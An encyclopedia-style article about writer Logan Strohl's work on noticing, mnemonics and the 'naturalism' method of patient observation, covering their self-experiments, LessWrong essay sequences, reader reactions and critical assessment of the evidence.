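# Logan Strohl: writing on noticing and the naturalism method

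## Career and early writing on noticing and memory

Logan Strohl is a writer and teacher of applied rationality, the attempt to train habits of thought that make beliefs more accurate and actions more effective. Their early essays carried the byline Brienne. Strohl is best known for naturalism, a method of learning through patient attention to one's own experience, which they set out in essay sequences between 2022 and 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum for writing about rationality and AI. LessWrong's *Naturalism* page summarizes the method in one sentence: "Knowing the territory takes patient and direct observation." "Territory" comes from a metaphor that rationality writers often use, in which a person's concepts and beliefs are the map, the world they describe is the territory, and people easily mistake one for the other.

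Strohl's work began in 2013 with a question about what the art of rationality was missing. Strohl published the first attempts at an answer on a personal blog, Agenty Duck. The first was an essay on noticing in September 2014, followed in 2016 by pieces on memory and on composing a speech (*Sentiment Shaping and Tuning*).

Strohl also worked at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded in 2012. CFAR ran about 60 workshops on thinking techniques between then and early 2020, each four and a half days long, and began inviting people to new ones in 2025. Its staff page lists Strohl among former staff under "Research & Instructor", without dates. A former colleague, listing from memory who was there in October 2018, put Strohl among the part-time staff. Strohl had left by spring 2021, when the Long-Term Future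 Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-run future, described Strohl in its May 2021 grant report as having "previously worked with" CFAR and now running an independent project.

That May and June they taught an online nature course, which they described in the Agenty Duck post *Announcing "Original Seeing With a Focus On Life"* (2021). The first naturalism sequence followed in February 2022, and Strohl announced a second in June 2023. In the newest Agenty Duck entry, dated 1 January 2026, Strohl directs readers to a Substack newsletter that deliberately has no set topic or genre. The newsletter directory Reletter lists 22 issues of *Logan's Substack*, all free.

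### Noticing before responding

In Agenty Duck's *What It's Like To Notice Things* (2014), Strohl argued that a person can learn any number of thinking techniques and get nothing from them if they don't notice when to use one. Strohl compared this to baseball, where even the most skilled batter is no use if they don't notice the ball, and a powerful hit is wasted if it flies straight to an opponent the batter never saw. The ball represents an opportunity and the opponent an obstacle, and Strohl claimed that every successful use of a rationality skill begins with noticing one or the other.

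Strohl made this claim tentatively, writing "I'm making this up right this moment" and adding that they still thought it was true. Some people had already told them it was close to a tautology, since nobody responds to a thing they haven't noticed. Strohl answered that a skill on which all the others depend is worth training deliberately, however obvious that dependence may be. The objection has some force against the claim but none against the training proposal, which could easily turn out false. Noticing might not improve with practice, or it might improve only when a person practises it together with the response.

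Rationality writers already talked about "noticing confusion", a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped the LessWrong community. Strohl thought Yudkowsky had written mostly about what confusion implies and little about noticing it.

To look at noticing by itself, Strohl turned to phenomenology, the careful description of experience as it appears, kept apart from what one infers from it. Someone who sees a twig sticking out of water might ask what force bends it. A phenomenologist asks why it looks bent, whether other things look bent in water, and whether the viewing angle makes a difference. In the same way, nobody looking at a cube sees six sides; they see three at most and fill in the rest. This matters for reasoning because a person who can't separate "the twig is bent" from "the twig looks bent" has no room for a second hypothesis. (Strohl had no patience with the philosophers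 themselves, and advised readers not to bother with Husserl and Heidegger.)

Strohl's first self-experiment was about rain. Before any fell, they asked themselves what noticing it would feel like and took the first answer that came, a vague, general "rainyness" with few sensory details. Then they waited, absorbed in a book under a cloudy sky.

The experience differed from the prediction. Strohl was at first only faintly aware of the cloud and humidity, and noticed them more as the air cooled and the wind picked up. Then Strohl felt a cool, dull pinprick on one arm, looked, saw water and recognised a raindrop. Over about half a second, many sensations entered their awareness together: the darkness, the grey-blue sky, a sound on the leaves like television static, the smell of damp earth and the word "rain" in their inner speech. They then felt something like a mental step backward, and a sense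 that memories of other rain were within reach. The general feeling of rainyness, which was all Strohl had predicted, came two seconds after the drop.

Strohl called the half-second jump "noticing" and the pinprick, which they estimated took about a fifth of a second, the "noticing trigger". This is close to the definition they settled on years later, the rapid reallocation of attention to something that had little of it a moment before. To catch a mental event, it is better to watch for the pinprick than to wait for the summary feeling, which comes a couple of seconds late. By then, a person may already have given a defensive answer or dropped an unwelcome thought.

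Strohl said that people can, with practice, time their own experience to the millisecond, and pointed to a month of short daily sessions, then about a week of several a day, on the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, a test of how fast a person reacts to a signal. The test gives feedback on reaction speed, but it doesn't obviously calibrate anyone's memory of how long a feeling lasted, and Strohl doesn't mention using a clock. The reported order of events is more believable than the timings in milliseconds, though even the order is based on a single shower.

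### Counting red roofs

In the second experiment, Strohl tested whether noticing improves with repetition. They wanted an obvious target that they wouldn't be tempted to overlook. They were driving country roads about once a day, so they chose red barn roofs and snapped their fingers to mark each one they noticed.

| Drive | Target | Roofs noticed | State of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, out | Red barn roofs | 1 | Remembered the task near the destination, then searched |
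| Day 1, back | Red barn roofs | 2 | Searching, until the mind wandered |
| Day 2, out and back | All red roofs | About 15, then about 7 | Searching less intently, project still in mind |
| Day 2, second trip | All red roofs | 1 described | In the middle of an unrelated thought |
| Day 3, out and back | All red roofs | 20 to 30 each way | Often in the background |
| Next drive, out | Red barn roofs again | No count | Wider habit fading |
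| Next drive, back | Red barn roofs | About 10 | 7 while thinking of other things |

Three roofs in a day gave too little practice, so on day two Strohl widened the target from barns to every kind of building. They noticed only one roof on that day's second trip, but it excited them because their eyes stopped on it while they were thinking about something else, and they felt the same jump of sensations as with the rain. Searching for roofs had been like holding out a box with a roof-shaped hole and waiting for something to drop in. Now the habit Strohl had deliberately built worked without conscious effort, as though they had been wearing the box as a hat and had forgotten about it.

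By the third day, Strohl was noticing roofs so often that it interrupted their thoughts and became annoying, so they went back to noticing only barns. Their hand started to rise at the first three irrelevant roofs. A mental reminder was enough for the next couple, and the urge was almost gone by the end of a fifteen-minute drive.

This is thin evidence, and Strohl called the exercises "silly tests". One person chose the target, did the noticing and kept the count, with no comparison of any kind. Nobody counted the roofs Strohl missed. Strohl thought they were noticing nearly all the red roofs by day three but said it would take more days to be sure. The increase from day one to day two may be entirely due to switching to a more common target. Day three followed the same route to the store as day two, so remembering where the red roofs were could explain part of that day's gain. The fairest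 comparison is between the barn counts. Strohl noticed three barns on the first day, all during a deliberate search, and about ten on one later drive home, most of them while thinking about other things. That does look like learning, provided the two roads had similar numbers of barns.

The quick fading is hard to reconcile with the idea that noticing is a general ability. A general ability shouldn't weaken within fifteen minutes because the person has lost interest in houses. Strohl seems instead to have trained a response to one cue, snapping their fingers at the sight of a red roof.

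Strohl's plan for going further fits that reading, since it takes cues one at a time. They would next target something internal but neutral, such as the word "tomorrow" in inner speech, and later something useful, such as curiosity about what another person is thinking. They would repeat the rain exercise to find the exact sensation that comes first, use the roof exercise to practise catching it, and then add a response, such as checking whether the person is busy and asking. Psychologists call a plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y" an implementation intention, and Strohl recommended such plans to LessWrong readers. Their own contribution was the work on noticing X. They wrote that separating noticing from responding lets you "recognize reality even before you know what to do with it."

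It is unclear whether practice at noticing red barn roofs helps people notice reactions such as defensiveness in an argument. Defensiveness is faint when it begins, and people often don't want to know they feel it, whereas a barn roof is easy to see and unthreatening.

### What readers made of it

Strohl also posted the essay on LessWrong, where some replies were about its presentation. One reader objected that the point came only in the last paragraph, after a long account of errands and roofs. Another compared the essay with a post by Strohl about deferring, which people could try almost at once, whereas a habit takes time to train.

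Others asked what finer perception is good for. A reader who was building a phone app to teach unfamiliar speech sounds took a kinder view of the phenomenologists, arguing that someone who has learned to make a distinction will sound obscure to anyone who hasn't. This reader thought the key question was where such distinctions matter, and suggested musical pitch, spices, breathing and emotions. Another reader reported learning to tell the flags of Chad and Romania apart on a phone, after starting no better than chance. The app-builder wasn't sure that the real flags differ consistently, since flag makers may use slightly different shades, in which case the training had only taught a difference between two image files.

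Strohl had also mentioned that, after memorising names and faces, they could tell within half a second of seeing a face whether they would recall the name in the next five seconds. A commenter had noticed the same thing with flashcards, which they would mark "easy" before recalling the answer. The app-builder, who typed out every answer, replied that they often felt sure of a card and then got it wrong. This is a more serious worry than the missing control group, because a feeling can be vivid, repeatable and well described and still be a poor guide to what it seems to be about.

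The most striking story came from a fieldworker whose supervisor had sent them out on a very hot day to measure orchids of one species. They wanted to go home, but they noticed a plant that looked slightly wrong, then another with pale yellow flowers, then two growing together in a way the usual species never did. These were *Liparis loeselii*, which people had thought extinct in the area. Nobody had told the fieldworker to watch for that plant. It stood out because they knew the ordinary orchid so well, and snapping one's fingers at a target chosen in advance doesn't test that kind of noticing.

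A few people reported benefits, though nobody recorded how many tried the practice and gave up. An anonymous reader of the Agenty Duck post said that a weekend spent noticing how it feels to be distracted by an idea had greatly improved their ability to hold eye contact. More than four years later, a LessWrong commenter wrote that they had used noticing fairly consistently ever since Strohl first raised it, mostly on events lasting a few seconds, such as the sense that a project is doomed.

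### Tortoise skills

Strohl called skills that yield to small, steady effort "tortoise skills." *Tortoise Skills*, by AgentyDuck and Skyler Crossman, places skills on a grid with two axes, time and difficulty. Some skills come quickly, while others need many repetitions or a long chain of earlier skills. Difficulty means how hard it is to make progress and how likely one is to fail. Crossman adapted Strohl's post as a speech for Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony popular among rationalists.

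| | Quick to learn | Slow to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | Epiphanies, such as the idea of a variable in algebra | Wizardry |
| **Easy** | Bugfixes, meaning simple patches | Tortoise skills, such as free throws or driving a manual car |

Strohl used school mathematics to distinguish the two axes, which people tend to confuse. Long division can take a child quite a while, but its component skills are straightforward, and a child who has them all and a sheet of instructions may get it right on the first try. Understanding a variable requires a new kind of idea, which a pupil cannot partly grasp. Once the pupil has it, elementary algebra suddenly makes sense.

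Strohl couldn't think of any skill they had gained that didn't break down into bugfixes, epiphanies and many small, consistent efforts. On this view, wizardry consists of the same three things, so someone who wants a wizard's skill can ask which part of it needs daily practice. The argument is encouraging. It is also hard to refute, because it rests on one person's review of the skills they managed to learn and omits those they failed to learn.

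### Memory as a way of understanding

Noticing is about catching the right moment, and Strohl's work on memory is about recalling the right knowledge when that moment comes. *How Studying Mnemonics Changed the Way I Learn*, published on Agenty Duck in September 2016, is the main statement of this work.

Beginners in mnemonics start with linking. To remember "quail, Mars, roller coaster", one imagines a scene that joins the quail to Mars, then another that joins Mars to the roller coaster. Strohl often failed at this and learned more from the failures than from the technique. Imagining a quail beside the planet Mars links the two, but the link does not last. An image of the war god Mars spearing one's pet quail and waving it on his sword is much harder to forget. Strohl used such cases to list what makes an image memorable: it is concrete, emotional, vivid and dynamic, involves several senses,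 engages the person imagining it, and resembles a story.

These rest on a principle that Strohl named conceptual confluence, which is that an image should have the same structure as the idea it stands for. For example, bakers mix wet ingredients in one bowl and dry ones in another before combining the two. In the matching image, the eggs, water, oil and vanilla whirl around a paddling pool under a giant whisk, the flour, baking soda, salt and sugar play in a sandbox, and then the pool floods the sandbox. A cook who has set out two bowls and wonders why will think of the pool and the sandbox, and so remember the next step. The image therefore comes with its own trigger, which the roof-spotting was meant to supply.

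The example Strohl worked out most fully comes from control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity at a set level, as a thermostat does. They were reading an introduction to the subject in which one sentence introduced seven new terms. The *controller* receives a measurement, called the *input*. The *reference* is the target level for that measurement, and the *error* is the difference between the two. The resulting adjustment is the *output* or *feedback*, and the *actuator* is the physical part that carries it out.

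Strohl stopped reading and imagined a scene. A pot of water sits on a coal stove. Strohl drips some of the water into a sensor, part kazoo and part television remote, which gobbles it up and prints the temperature on ticker tape. They compare this temperature with the one in a large reference book. If the two don't match, they press a red button and a buzzer sounds. The buzz represents the error, and it is louder when the gap is bigger. The noise startles a grumbling mechanical arm, the actuator, into shovelling coal. The arm shovels faster when the buzz is louder, and the stove brings the water back to the temperature in the book.

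Strohl wanted a model whose parts acted on one another, so that the rest of the introduction would make sense, and was not trying to memorize terms to recite. By their own account, they could already learn twenty people's names in five minutes, which they classed under "silly party tricks". They would consider the model a success if they could write an equivalent of the difficult sentence after somebody deleted it. They also expected to notice any mistake, because the imagined machine would malfunction and they could then repair it.

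The machine misbehaves because its buzzer responds to the size of the gap and not to its direction. When the water is too hot, the arm shovels more coal and the water gets hotter still. A working controller keeps the sign of the error, *r* − *y*, where *r* is the reference and *y* is the measurement. The error is positive when the water is too cold and negative when it is too hot, and a negative error should at least stop the shovelling. Strohl doesn't mention the slip, and their test wouldn't catch it, since the original sentence mentions only "the difference". A learner could rewrite that sentence perfectly while picturing a machine that boils the pot dry. Imagining the scene once with hot water exposes the fault straight away, but a learner can't check a memorised definition this way. Vivid images give a learner something to inspect, but Strohl's stronger claim, that they had now explained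 control systems to the parts of the brain that matter for learning, holds only if the learner also inspects the images.

In December 2016 Strohl used the same techniques in reverse, to write. They removed the paragraph breaks from the draft of a speech and put in a break wherever the emotion seemed to change. They labelled each chunk with its emotion, listed the labels, and went through the list feeling each emotion in turn. Going straight from horror to curiosity jarred, so they put "grasping" between the two. They rearranged, added and cut until they had a little over thirty emotions in the shape of two falls and recoveries, the second larger than the first, and rebuilt the speech to match. Finally, they replaced abstract phrases with images, which they called tuning. For example, "Boats are exciting" might become John Masefield's "the wheel's kick, and the wind's song".

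Strohl gave the speech at the 2016 Bay Area Secular Solstice and got stronger praise for it than for anything they had made before. They guessed that shaping and tuning accounted for about a third of that. Like the quail and the stove, these techniques have no bearing on whether the words are true, since a false idea can be just as concrete, emotional and story-like as a correct one.

Later posts on Strohl's blog, Agenty Duck, return to looking and feeling. In August 2018 Strohl wrote about taking dozens of photographs of one slide. *Creative Focusing*, posted that October, presents Strohl's version of Focusing, the psychologist Eugene Gendlin's technique for getting at what one vaguely senses but can't yet put into words. In this version, which grew out of a class at an alumni workshop, one chooses an expressive medium such as sketching, poetry or music before turning to the vague sense.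 The Long-Term Future Fund later considered Gendlin's work an ancestor of naturalism. A July 2019 post recommends learning an author's aesthetic taste as a study tool, for use when something in the text provokes a feeling close to disagreement. By January 2021 Strohl was using the word "naturalism" in public, in *Catching the Spark*, a LessWrong essay on curiosity.

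## What Strohl means by naturalism

By early 2022, Strohl had been teaching naturalism for about two years and still had no straightforward answer for people who asked what it was. Strohl gave one in *Intro to Naturalism* (2022), a series of eight essays published on LessWrong between 13 and 24 February. The series explains the summary sentence "Knowing the territory takes patient and direct observation" a word or two at a time.

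The opening essay, *Intro to Naturalism: Orientation*, is by Strohl and Duncan Sabien, another LessWrong writer. Strohl wrote nearly all the rest of the series but said they were probably more this essay's editor than its author. Sabien insisted that Strohl describe naturalism in one short sentence.

Strohl says at the outset that they think the sentence is true but won't argue for it, present evidence, answer counterarguments or say what would change their mind. They also won't try to teach the method or show that it matters. They grant that readers are right to want evidence and argument. The sequence therefore can't count as support for naturalism, but readers can still check whether its terms are clear, and whether the sentence makes a claim worth disputing once Strohl has defined them.

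### A watch and some stars

*Orientation* begins with a saying about a man with one watch, who knows what time it is, and a man with two, who is never sure. A single watch gives a clear answer that seems more exact than it is, like a calculation that ignores significant figures. Its owner knows only the approximate time. Concepts have the same fault. They are usually accurate enough, and far better than having no way to sort the world, but people rely on them and forget about the error.

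The second image is a constellation. It is easy to remember that the Great Bear is only a set of stars that people have grouped for convenience. This is harder to remember with most concepts, because the idea of an eraser looks so much like an eraser. Strohl and Sabien want people to keep using concepts, but to know at any given moment whether they are dealing with the concept or the things it groups. They describe naturalism itself as a line drawn around a loose cluster of things.

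Comparing an eraser to a constellation exaggerates a little. Stars in one constellation can be hundreds of light years apart, but the parts of an eraser stick together and move as one, whatever people call them. Two essays later, Strohl acknowledges that there are real regions or patterns which it makes sense to call "tigers".

### Why "naturalism"

In philosophy, naturalism is the view that nothing supernatural exists, and many LessWrong readers assumed Strohl meant this. One reader was still unsure after several essays, so they gave a couple of them to ChatGPT and asked what Strohl meant.

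Strohl explains that philosophers contrast "natural" with "supernatural", while biologists contrast it with "artificial". Natural history is the practice of going to where animals live, watching them carefully and writing down what one sees, as Darwin, Audubon and Goodall mostly did. Strohl extends this practice to experience. To study confusion, for example, one tries to notice it when it occurs during an ordinary day.

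Strohl contrasts naturalism with deep meditation and with the thought experiments of early phenomenologists such as Husserl and Heidegger, who, in Strohl's view, tended to pin experiences down and examine them under clinical conditions. That is a poor description of Heidegger, whose best-known example is a person too absorbed in hammering to notice the hammer. The contrast with meditation is easier to accept, since a feeling that arises only in arguments with colleagues may never come up during meditation.

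Strohl asks readers to find the "natural habitat" of whatever they want to understand, such as a career problem or a place where their research is stuck. The closing essay on LessWrong gives the example of morels, mushrooms to look for under an old hardwood tree in a Midwestern forest in spring, about when the mayapples bloom. When one reader wanted to apply the idea to jealousy and nationalism, the first suggestions were a dance club and a political rally.

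Another reader objected that newts and dirt were far from their own work, and that patient curiosity about them seemed an inefficient way to make progress on it. Surely, the reader argued, the same attitude should apply to JavaScript. Strohl agreed that it applies to everything, but said newts are a good place to learn because it is hard to cheat when studying them. People can make up whatever they like about an operatic overture and never discover that they are wrong, but if they watch a real newt, they soon see their mistakes. Strohl compared someone who spends all their time among human-designed things to a person trying to learn about the world in a room made of mirrors. This is a reasonable case for starting with newts, provided the skill carries over to JavaScript.

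### Knowing

Strohl explains "knowing" with a quiz about water. The questions test bare familiarity (do you know what comes out of your kitchen faucet?), facts (at what temperature does water boil?), recognition (how does it sound when it pours into a cup?), predictive models (what happens to a beer bottle left in the freezer overnight?) and practical skill (can you swim?). Strohl calls all of these together "deep mastery", which is what "knowing" means in the summary sentence. Their other example is an average American driver, who may have spent more than three thousand hours at the wheel in ten years and slows down for a swerving car without deciding to.

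Deep mastery is much more than knowing the facts. Strohl asks readers who want to file it under "tacit versus explicit knowledge" to hold off. Such labels are useful, but they also stop curiosity, because people who have a name for something feel they already understand it.

Defining the word this way makes the summary sentence more plausible and less surprising, since hardly anyone expects to master swimming from a book. One reader still doubted that observation was the fastest route, and said they would start learning biology from textbooks rather than by staring at their dog. The summary sentence could still be true, because observation could be necessary without being the best place to begin.

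One reader asked a harder question, whether most American drivers must already have done patient and direct observation. If they have, ordinary practice supplies it and driving needs no special method. If they haven't, driving is a counterexample. Perhaps learners observe a great deal and stop once they are competent. In that case, the method should be most useful where everyday practice doesn't correct people's mistakes.

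### The territory

In *The Territory* (2022), Strohl describes getting lost in a national park. They held the map in front of their face and tried to follow the line marked "Canyon Trail", checking it more often as they grew more distressed. Then, probably from exhaustion, they lowered the map and saw a creek to the left and a steep hill ahead. The map's squiggly blue line and contour lines were drawings of that creek and hill. They found their car soon after. Strohl had always known that maps depict land, but had been acting as though the map were the place they had to cross.

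Strohl defines the territory as whatever is "made of something other than my own perceptions and interpretations." It is easy to confuse with "the much bigger map", Strohl's term for a more detailed version of one's own beliefs. Strohl thinks they used to make this mistake themselves.

Strohl changed their mind because of original seeing, which means observing a thing for oneself, without relying on a ready-made description of it. They began studying it under that name in 2018. An older LessWrong post, *Original Seeing*, quotes the passage from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* in which a student can't think of anything to write about the town of Bozeman. She is able to write once her subject is a single brick, because she has never heard anything about the brick that she could repeat.

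Strohl's brick was a SIM card tool, the small metal pin that opens a phone's card tray. They wrote down what it was, described its shape and colour, and then considered alternatives to each interpretation they noticed: the shadows might be drawn on a flat surface, and the pin could plant snapdragon seeds as well as open phones. Strohl also tested predictions, some of which were wrong. They expected a sharp, metallic taste and found it "calm, cool, perhaps lightly florid." By the end, it felt disrespectful to call the thing a SIM card tool. The taste test is the most convincing part of the exercise because, unlike thinking up new uses for the pin, it could show that Strohl was wrong.

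Taken literally, Strohl's definition doesn't count a person's experiences as territory, because they consist largely of perceptions and interpretations. Yet naturalism mostly studies experiences, and Strohl told a reader that people's minds are part of the territory. The same essay gives a better description of the territory as the thing that "resists my expectations, according to its own rules." Feelings can resist expectations, as the experience of noticing rain did in 2014.

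The reader was puzzled by mathematics, because someone working on a proof seems only to stare at a map, yet can still find that their expectations were wrong. Einstein, too, was sure of general relativity with very little new data. Strohl replied that people doing mathematics are obviously in contact with the territory, while Sabien suggested that mathematics is a map that clings to the territory unusually tightly. Strohl added that the distinction between map and territory may be only "cognitive first aid", useful in the way a tourniquet is. This is a large concession, because if hard thinking can count as contact, the summary sentence rules out much less than it first appears to.

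### Observation

Strohl uses "observation" to mean actual contact with the territory. If you meet someone attractive at a party, you might notice your attraction, then a smile, then your own curiosity, and each of these is an observation. If you then spend the following week wondering what the smile meant and whether you deserve to be loved, you collect no more data about the other person.

Strohl doesn't think seeing is enough either, and borrows Sherlock Holmes's remark to Watson, who has climbed the stairs to their rooms hundreds of times without learning that there are seventeen. Strohl doesn't know how many stairs lead to their own living room, and doesn't think the number matters. It matters more if a person has stopped observing what keeps them on their career path, because they won't think to look again.

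One reader thought this sounded similar to mindfulness. As they understood it, mindfulness means giving full attention to one thing, which could be a piece of analysis, but Strohl would class most analysis as work on the map.

### Patient observation

Strohl tells new students almost none of this and instead starts them on a daily habit of observation. *Patient Observation* (2022) explains why the habit matters. Without patience, Strohl writes, direct observation yields "something like a bag of tricks", which people use when it is convenient but not when they most need to.

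Patience includes tenacity, the small, regular effort of someone training for a marathon. Tenacity is close to what Strohl had earlier called tortoise skills. Patience also includes thoroughness, which means looking from many angles. Strohl practises this by looking at a pen as if it were a goose, and noticing that the hole at the front spoils an otherwise aerodynamic nose.

Openness, the remaining part, is the ability to observe "without desperation for an answer." Someone once told Strohl they were worried about being a narcissist and asked what to do about it. The person would have preferred a quick verdict, even a bad one, but Strohl suggested putting the question on hold for a good three months. In the meantime, the person could write down each time something related to the worry happened and what was going on in their head.

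Strohl calls the search for a verdict "certainty seeking". It involves listing evidence for and against a hypothesis, and it is the right approach for someone who already mostly understands the situation. But Strohl conjectures that someone who has had a problem for most of their life has probably conceived of it wrongly, and carefully testing the wrong concept won't help much.

Openness also needs free time. In *The Importance Of Being Bored* (2021), an Agenty Duck post, Strohl describes asking students to leave time in their day to be bored. Naturalism happens mostly in the background, so deliberate problem-solving has to "wait in the hall for a while". On one aimless country walk, Strohl was awestruck to see a raven do a barrel roll. They would never have gone out to investigate whether ravens can do aerobatics.

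A LessWrong reader who had read the essay three times liked the account of patience but wrote that the raven example was cool and didn't seem useful. They doubted that undirected attention would be as productive as attention with a goal. The essay offers a partial answer, which is to choose where to go with a purpose and stay open to what one finds there. The fieldworker who discovered a rare orchid while measuring common ones did this, though nobody knows how much fieldwork ends without such a discovery.

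### Direct observation

Strohl doesn't believe anyone perceives the world without interpreting it, but observation can be more or less direct. That depends on three things: the presence of whatever one is studying, how much of the person is paying attention, and sensation at the point of contact. For someone studying arms, an actual arm has more presence than a photograph, a photograph more than a memory, and a memory more than a description in a novel. Observing directly means going to the real thing, attending to it with one's whole mind, and setting preconceptions aside.

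Strohl uses the Ponzo illusion to illustrate how preconceptions can numb sensation. Two equal horizontal lines lie across a picture of railway tracks that narrow into the distance. The upper line looks longer because the viewer takes it to be farther away. Strohl argues that a viewer who sets aside that interpretation and sees two equal lines is in closer contact with the image.

A reader replied that Strohl had this backwards. The raw observation is that the upper line looks longer, and people later add the idea that the lines are equal, drawing on geometry and theories of vision. The objection is good because an impression can be raw without being accurate, as with Strohl's twig in water, and people know that the Ponzo lines are equal because they can measure them.

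In the comments, Strohl offered a better test of directness: how easily a person would find out if they were wrong. Strohl had read on several websites that cats love fresh chicken, but their new kitten spat it out. Reading more about cats would not have revealed that. By this test, measuring the Ponzo lines with a ruler is a very direct way to observe them, even though the illusion remains.

### Realness

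Between the essays on territory and observation, Strohl put a short interlude about something they hadn't worked out, which was why some things *feel* more real than others when everything that exists is real. Half asleep in a poetry lecture, Strohl once looked out the window and saw spider silk on a branch, with sunlight seeming to drip down the strands. It felt like waking from a dream, and the tree seemed more real than anything in the classroom. Their best guess was that such moments happen when a person stops focusing on the map, perhaps while also engaging with what is in front of them.

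Readers offered other explanations for the feeling of realness. One suspected that unfamiliar or surprising sensations cause it. A data analyst wrote that raw data meant nothing to them, but the right transformation revealed a clear mixture of two distributions: "And then it feels real." In that case a better interpretation produced the feeling, so a sense of realness may be a poor sign that someone has set interpretation aside.

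### Objections and second thoughts

One reader of *Orientation* wished that Strohl had stated the purpose of naturalism, and compared the sequence to a CFAR workshop that taught techniques without saying what they were for. Strohl does give a motive in passing in *Orientation*, writing that at some moments it is crucial to notice the interpretation one has placed on events, and that it is frightening that people might miss those moments. When another reader recommended following the sequence's guidance, Strohl replied that they wouldn't go so far as to say the sequence contained guidance.

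Somebody else found the move away from frames "scary". They relied on frames to organise what they knew, and feared losing something important. By the end of the sequence they were no longer afraid, and had concluded that frames are fine as long as a person also has direct observations to show when the frames are off. Strohl and Sabien say something similar about constellations.

Strohl reviewed the whole sequence, probably in the winter of 2023–24, since LessWrong published the results of its review of 2022 posts on 2 February 2024. They were proud of the sequence and thought it might be the best thing they had done so far, but doubted it was worth much on its own. They still considered the summary sentence accurate and nearly complete. They regretted publishing the abstract essays before the instructions and demonstrations, and said writers should almost always go from concrete to abstract.

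Strohl was also ready to drop the name "naturalism". Nineteenth-century natural history had helped them understand what they were doing, but most readers don't share that background. Realness might become central to a future version, "presumably after I manage to have more coherent thoughts" about it. Strohl and others thought the interlude on realness was the most important essay in the sequence, though it was the least connected to the rest.

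Strohl was least satisfied with "patient". They had not seen it clearly enough when they wrote about it, and it might be the wrong word. They had recently caught themselves claiming to be "at war with the relatively dumb versions of startup culture aesthetics". They thought that to explain patience properly they would also have to praise efficiency, rapid iteration and decisiveness, and either protect what those are good for or admit what is lost by being patient. One reader was especially keen to see this, writing that so much was happening so fast that they could tell they needed some kind of patience, but they didn't know how to go about it.

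## How a naturalist study is carried out

*Intro to Naturalism* explained an outlook but gave no instructions. Strohl supplied them in *The Nuts and Bolts of Naturalism*, a sequence of ten LessWrong essays, most of them from April and May 2023. *Introducing the Nuts and Bolts Of Naturalism* (2023) compares the sequence to a very detailed syllabus and says that nobody can learn naturalism from it alone, just as nobody learns the violin from a book. The program took about three months with Strohl as teacher. Strohl advises people working alone to read everything before they start and to expect their own study to depart from the plan.

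One reader summed up the method's purpose as helping people generate the true hypotheses rather than evaluate the ones they already have, and Strohl thought that was accurate. Another reader, who had liked Strohl's early writing on noticing, read both sequences and found little beyond "I pay attention and notice things".

Strohl's reply to the second reader best explains the order of the phases. Strohl conjectured that people can redirect their attention but, apart from the effects of things like caffeine and hunger, can't generally increase it. They later defined noticing as a rapid reallocation of attention, so if the supply is fixed, trying to notice more of everything is pointless. A person has to decide what deserves attention, learn to recognise it, and practise until their attention jumps to it every time. Only then do they have a moment in which to act differently. The conjecture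 also implies that training attention on one thing leaves less for other things, which fits the way red roofs kept interrupting Strohl's thoughts in 2014.

| Stage | What the person does | What they write down | When they move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting started | Finds a question that makes them curious | What they believe, what it assumes, what they wonder | When they are curious about something in particular and have begun to see it afresh |
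| Locating fulcrum experiences | Guesses which experiences matter and watches for them | Guesses, and how each one turned out | When one experience holds their interest, often after two to four weeks |
| Getting your eyes on | Examines a few instances closely | About three detailed descriptions in a week | When the experience is often on their mind and begins to stand out |
| Collection | Tries to catch every instance | A daily tally and short notes | When tallies level off and predictions stop changing, after a week to a few months |
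| Experimentation | Does something unusual just before the experience | What happens next | No fixed end |

Strohl almost never goes straight through. They return to the search for a fulcrum experience at least once in every study.

### Getting started

*Getting Started With Naturalism* describes several ways to begin a study. A person who barely knows what interests them can keep a log for a week, with entries as short as "Kid crying on tram, mom said stop. Should she?" Someone who isn't used to noticing anything on purpose can practise by noticing smells. Strohl wishes everyone would take their nature study course first.

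*Catching the Spark* describes the most thorough option. While using Pythagoras's theorem to design a greenhouse roof, Strohl felt a flicker of curiosity. They tried out words for it until "inevitability" seemed to fit, and arrived at a one-sentence "story": "I want mastery over the relative arrangements of physical properties." They then listed two dozen assumptions in that sentence, however obvious, and turned the interesting ones into questions, such as why proof feels so close to mastery. The last step is to choose one question as a "quest". Taking the sentence apart matters because a familiar idea looks like a single piece, just as "L-M-N-O" in the alphabet song sounded to Strohl as a child like one letter, "elemeno".

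This stage goes wrong when somebody is desperate for a problem to disappear. Unless they restate the problem as something they could understand, naturalism probably isn't right for them. Strohl admits that the procedure can also be "quite a slog", and often spends only a few minutes on each part.

### Locating fulcrum experiences

A fulcrum experience is one that is likely to change how a person understands the subject if they observe it closely. Strohl's example is fear, which they observed while studying courage. They had assumed that being courageous meant doing things they were afraid of. After paying close attention to fear and seeing the range of ways their mind reacted to it, they abandoned that assumption. They came to think that courage depends less on which actions a person takes than on where those actions come from and how they fit the person's values.

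The hard part is finding such an experience in advance. To find one, Strohl asks where the data live. In one worked example, they want to know what leads them to form beliefs, apart from trying to guess the truth. They recall getting a bad grade on their first college logic exam and quickly concluding that they couldn't be a philosopher and would have to drop the class. Those beliefs seemed designed to relieve discomfort, so the data may live in moments when Strohl is trying to feel better.

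But nobody notices "relieving psychological discomfort" by that description, so the next step is to predict how such a moment will feel. The exam memory felt like writhing and reaching, but too intensely to expect in an ordinary week. So Strohl looked for the faintest version they could find as they wrote, and noticed that they were reaching for the next word while ignoring a slight restlessness. They would watch for sensations like these, at most three at a time, and tap their leg whenever they noticed one.

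The first guess about which experience to study is often wrong. People find themselves tapping for something that "shouldn't count", and Strohl says this stray experience often proves more important than the planned one. If the experience is too painful to watch, a person can study its opposite. If it never seems to happen, Strohl advises waiting three days anyway, since people sometimes misjudge how often something happens by a factor of ten.

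The main difficulty with naturalism is that the same person chooses the experience, observes it and judges whether the result is an insight. Strohl's definition requires only that the person come to relate to the subject differently, which can happen even if their beliefs become less accurate. To test a candidate for study, Strohl completes the sentence "If only I really understood what was happening in the moments when…" and checks for a feeling of possibility. That is a sensible way to pick something that will stay interesting for three months, but it can't show that the new idea of courage is better than the old one.

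A LessWrong reader had a related concern. They had expected a method for studying the world outside the mind, and asked for a second example as different as possible from the first, such as buoyancy. Strohl replied that no topic is really internal or external. The experiences come up while someone is stapling wire mesh in front of a better builder or revising an essay, Strohl said, and people only ever observe a thing through their reactions to it anyway. Sabien compared those reactions to light bouncing off an object.

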